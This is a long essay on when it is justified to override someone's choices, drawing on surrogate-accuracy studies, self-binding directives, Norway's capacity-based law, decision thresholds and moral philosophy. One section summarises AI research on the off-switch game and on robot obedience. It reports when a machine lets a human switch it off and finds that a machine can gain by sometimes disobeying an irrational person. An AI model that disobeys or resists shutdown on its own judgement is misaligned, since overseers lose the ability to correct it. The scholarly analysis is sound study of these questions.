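When a patient cannot make a treatment decision, doctors usually ask a *surrogate*, someone who decides on her behalf. The surrogate is supposed to say what the patient would choose. Researchers test this by asking both people about the same hypothetical illness and comparing their answers. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). Surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had already discussed treatment.

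A surrogate can predict a patient's choices fairly accurately without knowing the patient well. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, someone who always answers "refuse" will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. William Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that the most common preference predicted older patients' choices about life support as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did.

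Surrogates often seem to consult their own wishes. Angela Fagerlin, Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) studied this in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, with 60 students predicting a parent's choices and 361 older patients paired with their chosen surrogates. The predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the other person wanted, and most errors came from this projection. Projection was still more accurate than assuming the other person wanted the opposite, because relatives often agree.

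In a trial published the same year, Ditto and colleagues randomly assigned 401 older patients and their surrogates to different conditions. Some surrogates read the patient's written instructions before predicting the patient's choices, and some also discussed the instructions with the patient. Neither made the predictions significantly more accurate, though discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. This is discouraging for a son who relies on having known his mother all his life, but these surrogates were predicting choices about life support, which few people have seen a relative make.

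Shalowitz and colleagues have proposed predicting a patient's choice statistically instead, from the choices of people who resemble her. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues suggest training a language model on material from the patient herself, such as emails or earlier treatment decisions. This might avoid the problem of relatives projecting their own preferences onto her. But a model trained on what she wrote while healthy may miss how illness has changed her, and researchers would still have to check its predictions against her answers about imaginary cases. A prediction is most useful when the patient has said nothing. If she is refusing treatment and a program predicts that she would accept it, someone still has to explain why the prediction should count for more than her refusal.

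### Instructions to override oneself

A person who expects to become irrational can give the judge better evidence in advance through a *self-binding directive*, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, which authorises others to override her later. A woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she goes three nights without sleep and starts giving away her savings, her husband should take her to hospital even if she objects. She has then stated her goal and endorsed the alternative herself, and she knows from experience what her episodes are like. The Maudsley researchers hoped their results would ease some worries about such documents, since most patients who regained capacity thought they had needed someone else to decide.

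Many people who might use self-binding directives want them. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written survey answers from 565 people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% were in favour, and most of them explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Another 12% were opposed, some because they thought their wishes when unwell were valid too. The respondents chose to take part, so the true level of support could differ.

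One objection to directives is that consent has to be revocable. If a woman asks a friend to push her off a high diving board if she loses her nerve, but says no at the edge, he should not push her. A defender of directives can answer that the diver still has the capacity to change her mind, while a patient writes a directive for a time when she will not. This answer depends on whether the patient has lost capacity, which doctors often find difficult to judge. That is less of a problem if the directive names events that others can check, as Flynn recommends, though an event such as three sleepless nights could have another cause, such as a new baby.

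The Netherlands has a self-binding law, in force since 2020, that lets people specify, while they are able to decide for themselves, when they should later receive compulsory care. A court must still authorise that care. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 provides for advance choice documents, which record what someone wants in a crisis. Clinicians must consider these documents, but patients cannot use them to authorise their own detention.

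### What happened when Norway stopped overriding some patients

Norway changed its mental health law on 1 September 2017 so that doctors could no longer compel patients who had the capacity to consent, unless they endangered their own life or the life or health of others. If there was doubt about whether a patient understood what consent involved, doctors had to let the patient refuse. Before the change, a severe mental illness and an evident need for treatment could be enough to justify compulsion. Some people had spent decades under *community treatment orders*, which require patients living at home to accept treatment. Sceptics feared that patients would drop out of care once they were free to.

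For *Increased autonomy with capacity-based mental health legislation in Norway* (2022), Wergeland, Fause and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose compulsory treatment orders had ended because clinicians now found them capable. More than two years later, almost all were receiving the same care as before, and most said they had not needed voluntary admissions. Two were back in compulsory care. Patients generally felt staff listened to them more, and several said they were no longer afraid to disagree.

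Several were also baffled, because they had not noticed any change in their condition. A woman whom the researchers call Klara was angry at first, fearing she would lose her care, and asked what the point of all those years of compulsion had been. Others still felt passive after being under orders for so long, or worried that they would become acutely ill and again lose the right to decide.

Unlike approval studies, these interviews give some evidence about the alternative to an order, since the patients could compare life with and without one. The sample is small and probably skewed towards patients who did well. Fifty-five patients at the hospital met the criteria and 18 declined to be interviewed, and people who had left treatment and were doing badly may have been harder to reach. The 12 interviews cannot show how the reform affected patients across Norway. But most of these patients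 kept accepting treatment after they gained the right to refuse it, so they might have accepted it earlier without an order.

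## Models of how accurate the judgement must be

A doctor or relative who overrides someone can rarely be certain that the person is choosing badly. How sure they need to be depends on how much good they do if they are right and how much harm they do if they are wrong. They can calculate the required certainty from these two amounts with simple arithmetic, but they have to estimate the amounts themselves.

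### A threshold for overriding

Let *p* be the probability that a choice is a mistake by the chooser's own standards. *B* is what she gains if the judge corrects a mistake, and *C* is what she loses if he overrides a sound choice. *A* is the harm that the override does her in either case, such as humiliation or lost trust. Compared with leaving her alone, overriding her has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C − A

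which is positive only if

p > (C + A) / (B + C)

If B is 10, C is 6 and A is 2, the threshold is 8/16, or 0.5, so the judge should override her only if she is more likely than not to be mistaken. If A is at least as large as B, no degree of certainty justifies overriding her, because even correcting a real mistake would do her no good overall.

A can be large even when the chooser is plainly wrong. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) compares Mill's man at the unsafe bridge with a woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook or spend her own money. The man doesn't mind giving up his belief that the bridge is safe, so any annoyance soon passes. The woman feels that others no longer treat her as an equal, and explaining their reasons to her is unlikely to change this. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* points out that a formal finding of incompetence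 can also lead to further interference in a person's life.

The formula doesn't use the cause claim. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2024) shows that people's welfare depends on how often they choose worse options and how much they lose by it, whatever mental process is responsible. Even a large error in someone's beliefs may not harm her. In the earlier example of the three readings, riding was better than staying if the risk of a crash was below 10 in 10,000. If the true risk is 3 in 10,000 and the mother thinks it is 9, she is badly wrong but still gets in the car. Her son would have a reason to override her only if her error changed what she did.

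### The flight in numbers

Suppose the values of B, C and A above apply to the flight. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before considering how his mother would react to the two beers, the son thinks there is a 0.2 probability that grief has made her irrational about drivers who drink. If it has, she would refuse the ride with probability 0.8. If it hasn't, she would refuse with probability 0.3. To keep things simple, assume that an irrational refusal is always a mistake and a rational one never is. Given that she would refuse, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a mistake

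p = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4

Her refusal doubles the probability that she is irrational to 0.4, but that is still below the threshold of 0.5, so he should tell her about the beers.

If he instead thinks that a rational person would refuse only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.16/0.20, or 0.8, and he keeps quiet. His mother's behaviour and his earlier opinion of her are the same as before, and only his estimate of how often rational people refuse has changed. Someone who overestimates how many people share his preferences could easily set that estimate too low.

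His own interests can also reverse the decision. Suppose he goes back to the first estimate but counts catching his own plane as a gain of 4. He gets this whether or not his mother is mistaken, so the threshold falls to (6 + 2 − 4)/16, or 0.25, and a probability of 0.4 is now enough. If he valued the flight at 8, the threshold would be zero, and he would override her however unlikely she was to be mistaken. His interests may also affect his decision without his noticing, since a stake in the outcome can distort people's estimates of the facts.

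### False alarms when incapacity is rare

The prior of 0.2 has a large effect on the son's answer, and base rates also have a large effect in hospitals. In the Lausanne ward study, the chief residents correctly identified 96.5% of the patients who had capacity, but only 62% of their findings of incapacity agreed with the psychiatrist's. Because 143 of the 157 patients had capacity, even a small error rate produced about 5 wrong findings of incapacity alongside 8 correct ones.

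Fassassi and colleagues also tried a questionnaire designed to test capacity. Of the patients who had capacity, 91.6% passed, but 12 of the 17 patients who failed also had capacity.

The table applies the chief residents' error rates to 1,000 patients on three imaginary wards.

| Patients who lack capacity | Incapable patients correctly identified | Capable patients wrongly judged incapable | Findings of incapacity that are right |
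|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 35 | 14% |
| 9%, as in Lausanne | 51 | 32 | 62% |
| 50% | 286 | 17 | 94% |

The doctors are equally skilled in all three rows. In practice their error rates would probably change as well, because patients on another ward might be easier or harder to judge.

With the values used for the flight, a 62% chance of being right would justify an override. If A were 4 instead of 2, the threshold would be 62.5% and a 62% chance would not be enough, so a small change in how much people mind interference could determine whether an override is justified.

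Doctors can improve these odds by looking more closely at patients who are more likely to lack capacity. The Lausanne staff disagreed with one another about 22 patients, and the psychiatrist judged half of them incapable, compared with 9% of all the patients she assessed. Fassassi and colleagues suggest calling in a psychiatrist when a team disagrees.

### Rules for many people

A government that restricts everyone's choices has to consider how many people would otherwise choose badly. Manski and Sheshinski point out that if everyone had the same known preferences, the government could simply require the best option. When preferences differ, requiring one option helps some people and harms others. For example, a minimum age for drawing a pension stops short-sighted people from retiring too early, but hurts those with good reasons to stop work sooner, such as poor health.

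One response is to look for restrictions that barely burden sensible people, such as a cooling-off period after a large purchase. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, call this *asymmetric paternalism*. If the cooling-off period saves a mistaken buyer 10 points, and C and A are both only 0.5, the threshold is 1/10.5, or slightly under 10%. The rule could then be worthwhile even if nine in ten buyers knew what they were doing.

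Manski and Sheshinski warn that planners rarely know enough to find the best policy. Even a good randomised trial can show only which treatment works best on average, not how well patients and doctors would choose if left to themselves, so it can't show on its own that requiring the treatment would be an improvement.

*Minimax regret* is a way to decide without knowing how likely a mistake is. For each option, one works out the most one could lose by not having chosen the other, then picks the option with the smaller loss. If the son overrides a sound choice, his mother loses C + A, or 8 points. If he leaves a mistake alone, she misses out on B − A, also 8, so the rule favours neither option. If A were 3, the losses would be 9 and 7, and he should leave her alone. He no longer needs to estimate p, but he still needs to know how much each outcome matters to her.

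### Letting a fallible person decide

A judge who doubts someone's reasoning can still tell her his plan and let her decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when this is better than acting without her. Their question was when a machine would let a person switch it off, but the reasoning also applies to human judges.

The machine in their model is considering an action. Its only aim is to benefit the person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the machine off.

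Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and she always decides correctly, she allows only good actions, which is worth 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4, the probability that the machine would be wrong if it acted. So when the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the machine should let the person decide if she is less likely than it is to make a mistake. She might meet this standard even if she is quite irrational. Evidence that someone often makes mistakes does not show that whoever is judging them makes fewer.

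Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by waiting for a fully rational person to decide whether it should act. It does better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because her decision then gives it useful information. If the machine is certain what the action is worth to her, it has reason to wait only if she never errs. As an example of someone the machine should not wait for, they describe a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, and say it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

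They also derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options. It applies when the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, and E[π′] is how quickly, on average, this probability rises as the action becomes more valuable to her. Pr(correction) is the probability that she reverses the machine's best guess. Waiting is most useful when the machine is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on whether the action is good for her. If she were just as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, the first term would be zero, and letting her decide would be no better than deciding at random.

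In their model, a fallible person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting, she is wrong 27% of the time about an action worth 10 points but 5% of the time about one worth 30. This may be too optimistic for someone who becomes more afraid as the danger grows, and who therefore might reason worst about the most important decisions. My simpler example with a fixed error rate e avoids that assumption, but it makes mistakes equally likely in trivial and serious decisions.

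The model also leaves out the harm of overriding someone. If going ahead without asking harms her by 2 points, acting at once has an average value of zero, and waiting is better as long as she errs less than 60% of the time. The son has a further reason to distrust his calculation, because he also wants to catch a plane, whereas the machine's only objective is the person's good.

Later papers relax other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person is not fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the machine may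 each know things that the other does not, so the person can reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer. The mother would probably agree to be driven to the airport because nobody has told her about the beers, so her agreement would not be evidence that the drive was good for her.

### Judges who have the wrong idea of a person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a machine that receives a series of orders from a person and learns from them what she wants. They prove that when the machine models her correctly, always obeying is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. The more irrational she is, the more the machine can eventually gain by sometimes disobeying, but her orders are also poorer evidence of what she wants, so it takes longer to learn. The people who would benefit most from a well-informed override may therefore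 be the hardest to understand.

The result changes if the machine's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features of each action. When the machine's model left out some of these features, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included features the person did not care about, the machine obeyed more than it should have but still did better than if it had always obeyed. They conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few.

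The daughter who wants to cancel her father's washing-machine insurance would make the more dangerous error if she assumed that only money matters to him, because she would then conclude that he is irrational. She may be wrong to suppose that he also values having someone to phone, but considering the possibility does little harm.

Milli and colleagues also describe a way for the machine to check its model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one would be the best choice under at least one set of preferences it can represent. If many of the orders fail this test, the model is probably missing something, so the machine keeps obeying. Similarly, a human judge who keeps finding someone's choices inexplicable should first suspect that he has misunderstood what she wants. The check worked in simulations where people made only random mistakes, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge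 that real people's mistakes are not just random.

### Several people who could each interfere

Suppose the father's policy is worth keeping, but he has five relatives who could each cancel it without asking the others. Each of them considers the matter independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to cancel. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any member of a group can act alone. The decision then depends on whoever is most enthusiastic about acting, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits, even if everyone means well and nobody is biased.

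One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, he should do so if he estimates the benefit to be above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if his estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. This is because a person's decision makes a difference only when the others have decided not to act, and their restraint is evidence against acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their fallibility in this way largely avoid the problem.

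The relatives could also vote. A majority would wrongly cancel the policy less than 1% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. Requiring everyone to agree would make a wrong override even rarer, but it would let any one relative block an override that the father needed. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, 41% of the overrides he needed would fail.

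A vote helps much less if the relatives tend to make the same mistakes. If they are always right or wrong together, the chance of a wrong override is 10% with or without a vote. If they can't talk to one another, each could try to imagine how the others would vote, but people who overestimate agreement would do this badly. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, including the father, who has already said what he wants.

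Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, on which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, but they reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. Ellsberg's success does little to support a relative who acts alone to keep someone uninformed, because he gave the public information that its government had withheld.

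### Whether riskier choices need more capacity

An English court ruled in Re T that "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." On this view, a patient might be capable of choosing between two similar antibiotics but not of refusing life support. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* said they worked this way. In one case, an assessor decided that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing could not choose what to eat. A speech therapist then found that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist judged her capable. The lower risk may explain the change, but the two assessors might have disagreed anyway.

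Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against risk-sensitive assessment. Of these, 22 held that a riskier choice requires greater ability. Another 12 held that the required ability stays the same but that doctors should have stronger evidence of it when the risk is higher. The remaining 7 endorsed neither view.

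A common argument for adjusting the standard is that doing so balances two errors: letting an incapable patient harm herself and overriding a capable one. The first error becomes worse as the danger grows. The threshold formula gives this argument some support. If B rises from 10 to 100 because a mistaken refusal would be fatal, and C and A stay at 6 and 2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 8/106, or about 0.08. Doctors could then override a patient who was 90% likely to be making the right choice for herself.

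This assumes that wrongly overriding her would do no more harm than before, which is often false. The woman who refused dialysis did not want the life that her doctors hoped to save. If her refusal was sound, forcing her to live it might have been as bad for her as losing a life she wanted. If B and C are both 100, the threshold is 0.51. The seriousness of a decision justifies overriding someone on weaker evidence only if mistakenly leaving her alone would be much worse than mistakenly interfering.

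Many critics object that the adjustable standard lets doctors disguise paternalism as an assessment of capacity. A doctor who dislikes a patient's decision could call it risky and raise the standard until the patient fails. The promise to respect capable patients would then mean very little. Defenders answer that risk is only one part of the assessment, which also considers the patient's abilities.

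The most discussed objection is that if refusing an operation is much more dangerous than accepting it, a patient could be capable of consenting but incapable of refusing. The philosopher Mark Wicclair argues that this makes no sense, because someone able to make a choice should be able to choose either option. Some defenders accept the imbalance, while others say consenting and refusing are separate decisions that require different reasoning.

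Den Hartogh agrees with Wicclair but thinks his argument doesn't rule out a higher standard for riskier choices. A patient who can't validly refuse an operation can't validly consent to it either. If doctors find her incapable after she refuses and she then changes her mind, they still need consent from whoever represents her. But the standard for the whole choice could be higher whenever one option is dangerous, whichever she prefers. Doctors may assess her because she refused, as long as they accept that a finding of incapacity applies to consent as well as refusal.

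Part of this dispute is about what the word "capacity" means. Berens and Kim found that all nine publications that treated capacity as purely a matter of a person's abilities rejected a variable threshold, while 16 of the 17 that allowed other factors to count accepted a variable threshold. Den Hartogh would prefer doctors to say openly that they are weighing the patient's abilities, the harm she may suffer, her own values, and how badly an override would infringe her autonomy. She could then dispute their estimate of the harm, or the importance they give it, without first having to prove that she can reason.

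## Moral arguments on whether an accurate judgement is enough

If the son's calculations favour keeping quiet about the beers and are correct, he should keep quiet according to the threshold formula. Some philosophers would agree. Others would object, either because people in his position hardly ever have such good grounds or because even good grounds would not give him the right to act on them.

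### What people know about themselves

In *On Liberty*, Mill bases much of his case for liberty on the claim that even the most ordinary people can know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general assumptions about what is good for people. These assumptions may be false, and even when they are true, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply them. Mill adds that other people usually care little about someone's well-being compared with how much she cares about it herself, "except in cases of strong personal attachment".

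A son can claim that exception. But although his attachment gives him a reason to care about the answer, he can still get it wrong. Even surrogates chosen by the patients mispredicted their wishes about a third of the time.

Mill considers his strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct to be that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He trusts majorities more on how people should treat one another, because each member only has to judge how the conduct would affect himself. On conduct that affects nobody else, public opinion is at best some people's view of what is good for others, and often only their own preference. The patient judges in Cologne, who removed the options they would not have taken themselves, fit this description well.

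Both of Mill's claims describe what usually happens, and both have exceptions. Outsiders made better forecasts about students' theses than the students did, and a surgeon knows better than a bus driver how a gangrenous toe will progress. Outsiders may even know more about a person's future feelings than the person does. A newly paralysed man may say that life in a wheelchair would be worthless to him, but a doctor who has followed hundreds of such patients might predict better than he can how he will feel in two years. Richard Arneson describes a teenager who overreacts to a moderate setback and decides to kill himself. Most people would stop him, partly because they expect him to want to live again soon.

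Predicting that someone's values will change does not show which values should count. Suppose a woman of 30 spends so much on travel that she leaves herself very little for old age. She will probably regret it at 80, but she could argue that by then she will have forgotten how much the travel meant to her.

Knowing more is also a poor reason for overriding someone if the judge can share what he knows. The surgeon can explain the infection to the bus driver in five minutes, but the bus driver would find it much harder to convey what a seventh operation would be like for him. After the explanation, the bus driver has both kinds of information and the surgeon still has mostly one. Mill's officer at the unsafe bridge has no time to explain. The son does have time to tell his mother that he has drunk two beers, which is the most important fact that he knows and she doesn't.

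### Acting for someone's "real" self

A judge may admit that the chooser objects to an override but claim that, deep down, she wants it. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) describes how this idea can lead to tyranny. It distinguishes *negative liberty*, the absence of interference by other people, from *positive liberty*, being one's own master. People also talk of being slaves to their passions, as though each person had one self that ought to rule and another that ought to obey. They then call the ruling self the "real" one and identify it with reason or long-term interests. Others can then claim to know what the real self wants better than the person does. People may eventually identify the real self with something larger, such as a church or a state, whose leaders can torture people "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

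Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he rejects the further claim that because a person would choose something if he were rational, he has already chosen it, and so nobody is coercing him. By saying "Really, she wants to come" instead of "She would refuse, but I'm taking her for her own good," the son avoids admitting that he has something to justify.

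Ben-Moshe thinks a judge can sometimes legitimately appeal to a person's true self. In his main example, Mr R., a 42-year-old father of three, is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and will always need a ventilator. A few days later, with full decision-making capacity, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his condition, because she and the children mattered most to him. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

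Ben-Moshe compares the intern with a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's will because most of society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. He calls the doctor's reasoning *external paternalism* and the intern's *internal paternalism*, since the intern judges Mr R. by Mr R.'s own values. He thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify.

Mr R. might not care whether a stranger or his own earlier self is overruling him. Ben-Moshe answers that it matters whether Mr R. could come to accept the earlier values by thinking, rather than through a knock on the head or some other change that bypasses his reason. This limits how long the doctors can keep overruling him. If he still wants to die after discussing his situation over an extended period, they should concede that this may be what he really values. Ben-Moshe adds that doctors, or the relatives who advise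 them, should know the patient well, keep deliberating with him, and beware of imposing their own values. The son knows his mother well, but his plan depends on not discussing the matter with her.

These limits partly answer Berlin's objection, because a tyrant who speaks for people's real selves never lets them make the final decision. But it is still unclear which statement expresses Mr R.'s true self. He made the earlier one as a healthy man imagining paralysis, and he now knows something about what it is like. The intern thinks trauma has distorted Mr R.'s values, but Mr R. may instead have learned that his earlier view was wrong.

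Another objection is that even a perfectly rational version of a person might not have one definite answer about what to want. For example, a government might consider banning professional boxing for the boxers' own good. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant found that boxers in Chicago knew the business exploited them. They stayed because they thought exploitation was a fact of life, because a boxer doesn't have to flatter a boss to win, and because each expected to be the exception who became rich and famous. Only the last reason looks like wishful thinking.

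A perfectly rational version of one of these boxers might know the general facts about boxing but not how much pain or risk he can tolerate. He might favour a ban, in case he underestimates the danger of brain damage, or oppose one, since he could always decline to box. His choice depends on how much he values protection compared with having more options, which rationality doesn't settle. Telling him about his own temperament would not help much, because someone would have to decide whether his appetite for risk was part of his character or a failure to appreciate the danger.

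The son would have the same problem with an idealised version of his mother. Without her grief, she might get into the car. But some philosophers also count vivid imagination as an improvement in judgement, and if she fully imagined what a crash does to a family, she might refuse more firmly than before, so the son could choose whichever version agreed with him. The objection is much weaker when every plausible improvement leads to the same choice. The man with weedkiller in his lemonade bottle would put it down if he knew what was in it, and nobody can think of a sensible improvement that would make him drink it.

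### Whether being right gives anyone authority

Jonathan Quong's objection to paternalism would apply even if the judge knew exactly what the chooser wanted. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, sets out the argument from Quong's *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). Quong thinks that paternalists act on a negative judgement of someone's ability to advance her own interests, whether they doubt her reasoning, her willpower or her control of her emotions. Following John Rawls, he holds that citizens are equals partly because they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. In his view, treating an adult as if she lacked this ability, even temporarily, denies or diminishes her moral status. If the daughter cancelled her father's washing-machine policy behind his back, he might be glad of the extra £9 a month and still resent her for treating him like a child.

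Critics such as Sarah Conly and Jason Hanna ask how acting on a justified belief about someone's abilities can be wrong just because of the belief's content. A driving examiner who fails a candidate also acts on a low opinion of the candidate's abilities, but does not demean him. Turner sides with the critics. He thinks Quong's worry is about *social* status, meaning how other people regard and treat someone. If paternalism is likely to stigmatise people, that is a reason to be wary of it, but does not make it wrong in itself.

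Turner also argues that this makes paternalism easier to justify for a government than for a friend. A seat-belt law applies to every driver, so it singles nobody out. A friend who hides your car keys has judged you in particular, and you will have to see him again. Quong disagrees, arguing that general laws are disrespectful because they ignore differences between people, so someone who knows the individual is more likely to be justified. If Turner is right, the son's closeness gives him his evidence but also makes it worse for him to act on it.

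A defender of Quong could answer the critics by separating the belief from what the judge does with it. On this view, the daughter may believe that her father is hopeless with money and tell him so, but she wrongs him when she treats that belief as permission to make his decision. The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point about politics in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Some people may know better than others what a government should do, but it does not follow that they should be in charge. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

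Something other than knowledge might still give a judge authority. Parents may throw out their child's sweets, but a neighbour may not, even if he is a dietitian who knows far more about sugar than they do. The parents have authority partly because they are responsible for the child. The son has no such responsibility for a competent adult, however well he understands the effects of alcohol.

### When a failure of reason might justify an override

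Feinberg, a soft paternalist, thinks that a competent adult has something like a state's sovereignty over her own life. On his view, the officer may hold the man at the bridge long enough to find out whether he knows it is unsafe. If he does know, his own good gives the officer no reason to hold him any longer, however badly he will be hurt. The philosopher Kalle Grill calls this *invalidation*. Feinberg excludes the man's safety as a reason instead of weighing it against his liberty. Grill considers this unreasonable, partly because it would sometimes require people to let someone kill himself by accident when they could easily stop him.

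Rawls set conditions of a different kind for intervening in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage quoted in *Paternalistic Interventions* (Fernández Núñez, 2025). The person's reason or will must evidently have failed or be absent. Those who intervene must follow principles of justice and be guided by what they know of the person's more permanent aims and preferences, or else by *primary goods*, such as liberty and income, which Rawls thinks people want whatever their other aims. The fact that the person might consent later does not entitle them to attack her convictions and character by any means they like.

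The son would fail these conditions. He considers his mother generally rational, so her reason has not evidently failed. As far as he knows, her preference not to ride with people who have been drinking is one of her more permanent ones. The chance that she will forgive him at the gate does not help him.

Fernández Núñez argues that paternalism is justified only when the person's deliberation is flawed and the flaw is damaging enough. He criticises the legal philosopher José Juan Moreso for describing people in general as vulnerable without specifying what has gone wrong in their deliberation. He thinks this could justify far too much interference. Someone could misuse research on bias in the same way. If nearly everyone is biased, pointing to bias does not show whose goals others should override or who is fit to override them.

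Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, draws a bolder conclusion from the same research. She thinks people are so persistently irrational, and so little helped by trying harder, that governments should sometimes prevent them from making gravely harmful choices, such as smoking cigarettes. She is a weak paternalist, concerned with people's means and not their ends. A cigarette ban would help a smoker who wants above all to see his grandchildren grow up, but it would make a smoker who truly prefers the pleasure of smoking to a few more years of life worse off. Conly therefore needs evidence about how many smokers there are of each kind.

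For Conly, an accurate judgement is nearly enough. But she is defending public laws, which people can debate and repeal, and lawmakers can consult studies of thousands of smokers. The son has only two anecdotes to go on, and he is keeping his policy secret from the only person it applies to.

### The argument for fixed rules

One can believe that overriding people is sometimes right and still think that nobody should trust themselves to do it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggests that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of their group while they benefit themselves, which he describes as running on "corrupted hardware". A man who wants power may think that everyone would be better off if he had it, without noticing that self-interest produced the belief.

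His remedy is a rule that sounds contradictory, which is that for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. A rule against cheating only when the benefit is illusory wouldn't stop the people who most need it, because they believe the benefit is real. A son who resolves to keep quiet only when his mother really is being irrational has the same problem.

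Suppose ten sons are each certain that silence is best, and four of them are right. If a rule makes all ten speak, four mothers miss a flight needlessly and six avoid a ride they had good reason to refuse. The rule is an improvement unless a needless delay is worse than an unwanted risk. If nine of the ten sons were right, the rule might do more harm than good. So the argument depends on how badly self-interest distorts people's judgement. Yudkowsky's evolutionary story is speculative, but the students in the lawsuit experiment misjudged the award in their own favour even though doing so cost them money.

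Yudkowsky thinks such rules are useful to people who know their estimates are biased in a certain direction, but not right in themselves. People with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. For example, if they greatly overestimated the harm they did to others, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

Yudkowsky also considers a philosopher's thought experiment in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five. A human could refuse to answer, arguing that nobody with such unreliable hardware could be certain of that. He admits that this seems "like a dodge", because life can force such choices on people. For example, any legal system accepts some risk of jailing the innocent to jail the guilty.

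A fixed rule against overriding another person's goals is a problem in emergencies. A husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife might save her life, but the rule would forbid it. One solution is to apply the rule only when the person judging has something to gain, since the rule is meant to guard against self-interest. But people are bad at noticing what they stand to gain, and the husband also gains something if his wife lives, so the rule could still apply to him.

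It might be better to define the exceptions in advance by facts that other people can check. For instance, a judge could override someone who may well die before anyone can help her, as long as he promptly tells someone who can review what he has done. The husband could ring his wife's doctor that afternoon. The son could not use this exception, because missing a flight is not life-threatening and his plan works only if his mother doesn't find out. An exception for anything "urgent" would probably cover him, since a departure time feels urgent to the passenger.

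A rule can also change what people do beforehand. If staying silent works this week, the son may have a couple of beers next week when he knows he will soon be driving his mother. Knowing he will have to tell her about them gives him a good reason to wait to drink until he gets home.

### Force, deception and persuasion

Mill allows people to influence one another in many ways short of compulsion. They may advise a man, urge him to be stronger-willed, and press their opinions on him when he hasn't asked. But he makes the final decision, and Mill thinks the mistakes he makes by ignoring advice are a much smaller evil than letting others constrain him for his own good.

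Using less force does not always mean treating someone better, so deception may not be the compromise between persuasion and force that it appears to be. A driver may hardly mind the threat of a fine for not wearing a seat belt. A man may be furious to learn that his wife has been secretly watering down his whisky for a year, although she never forced him to do anything.

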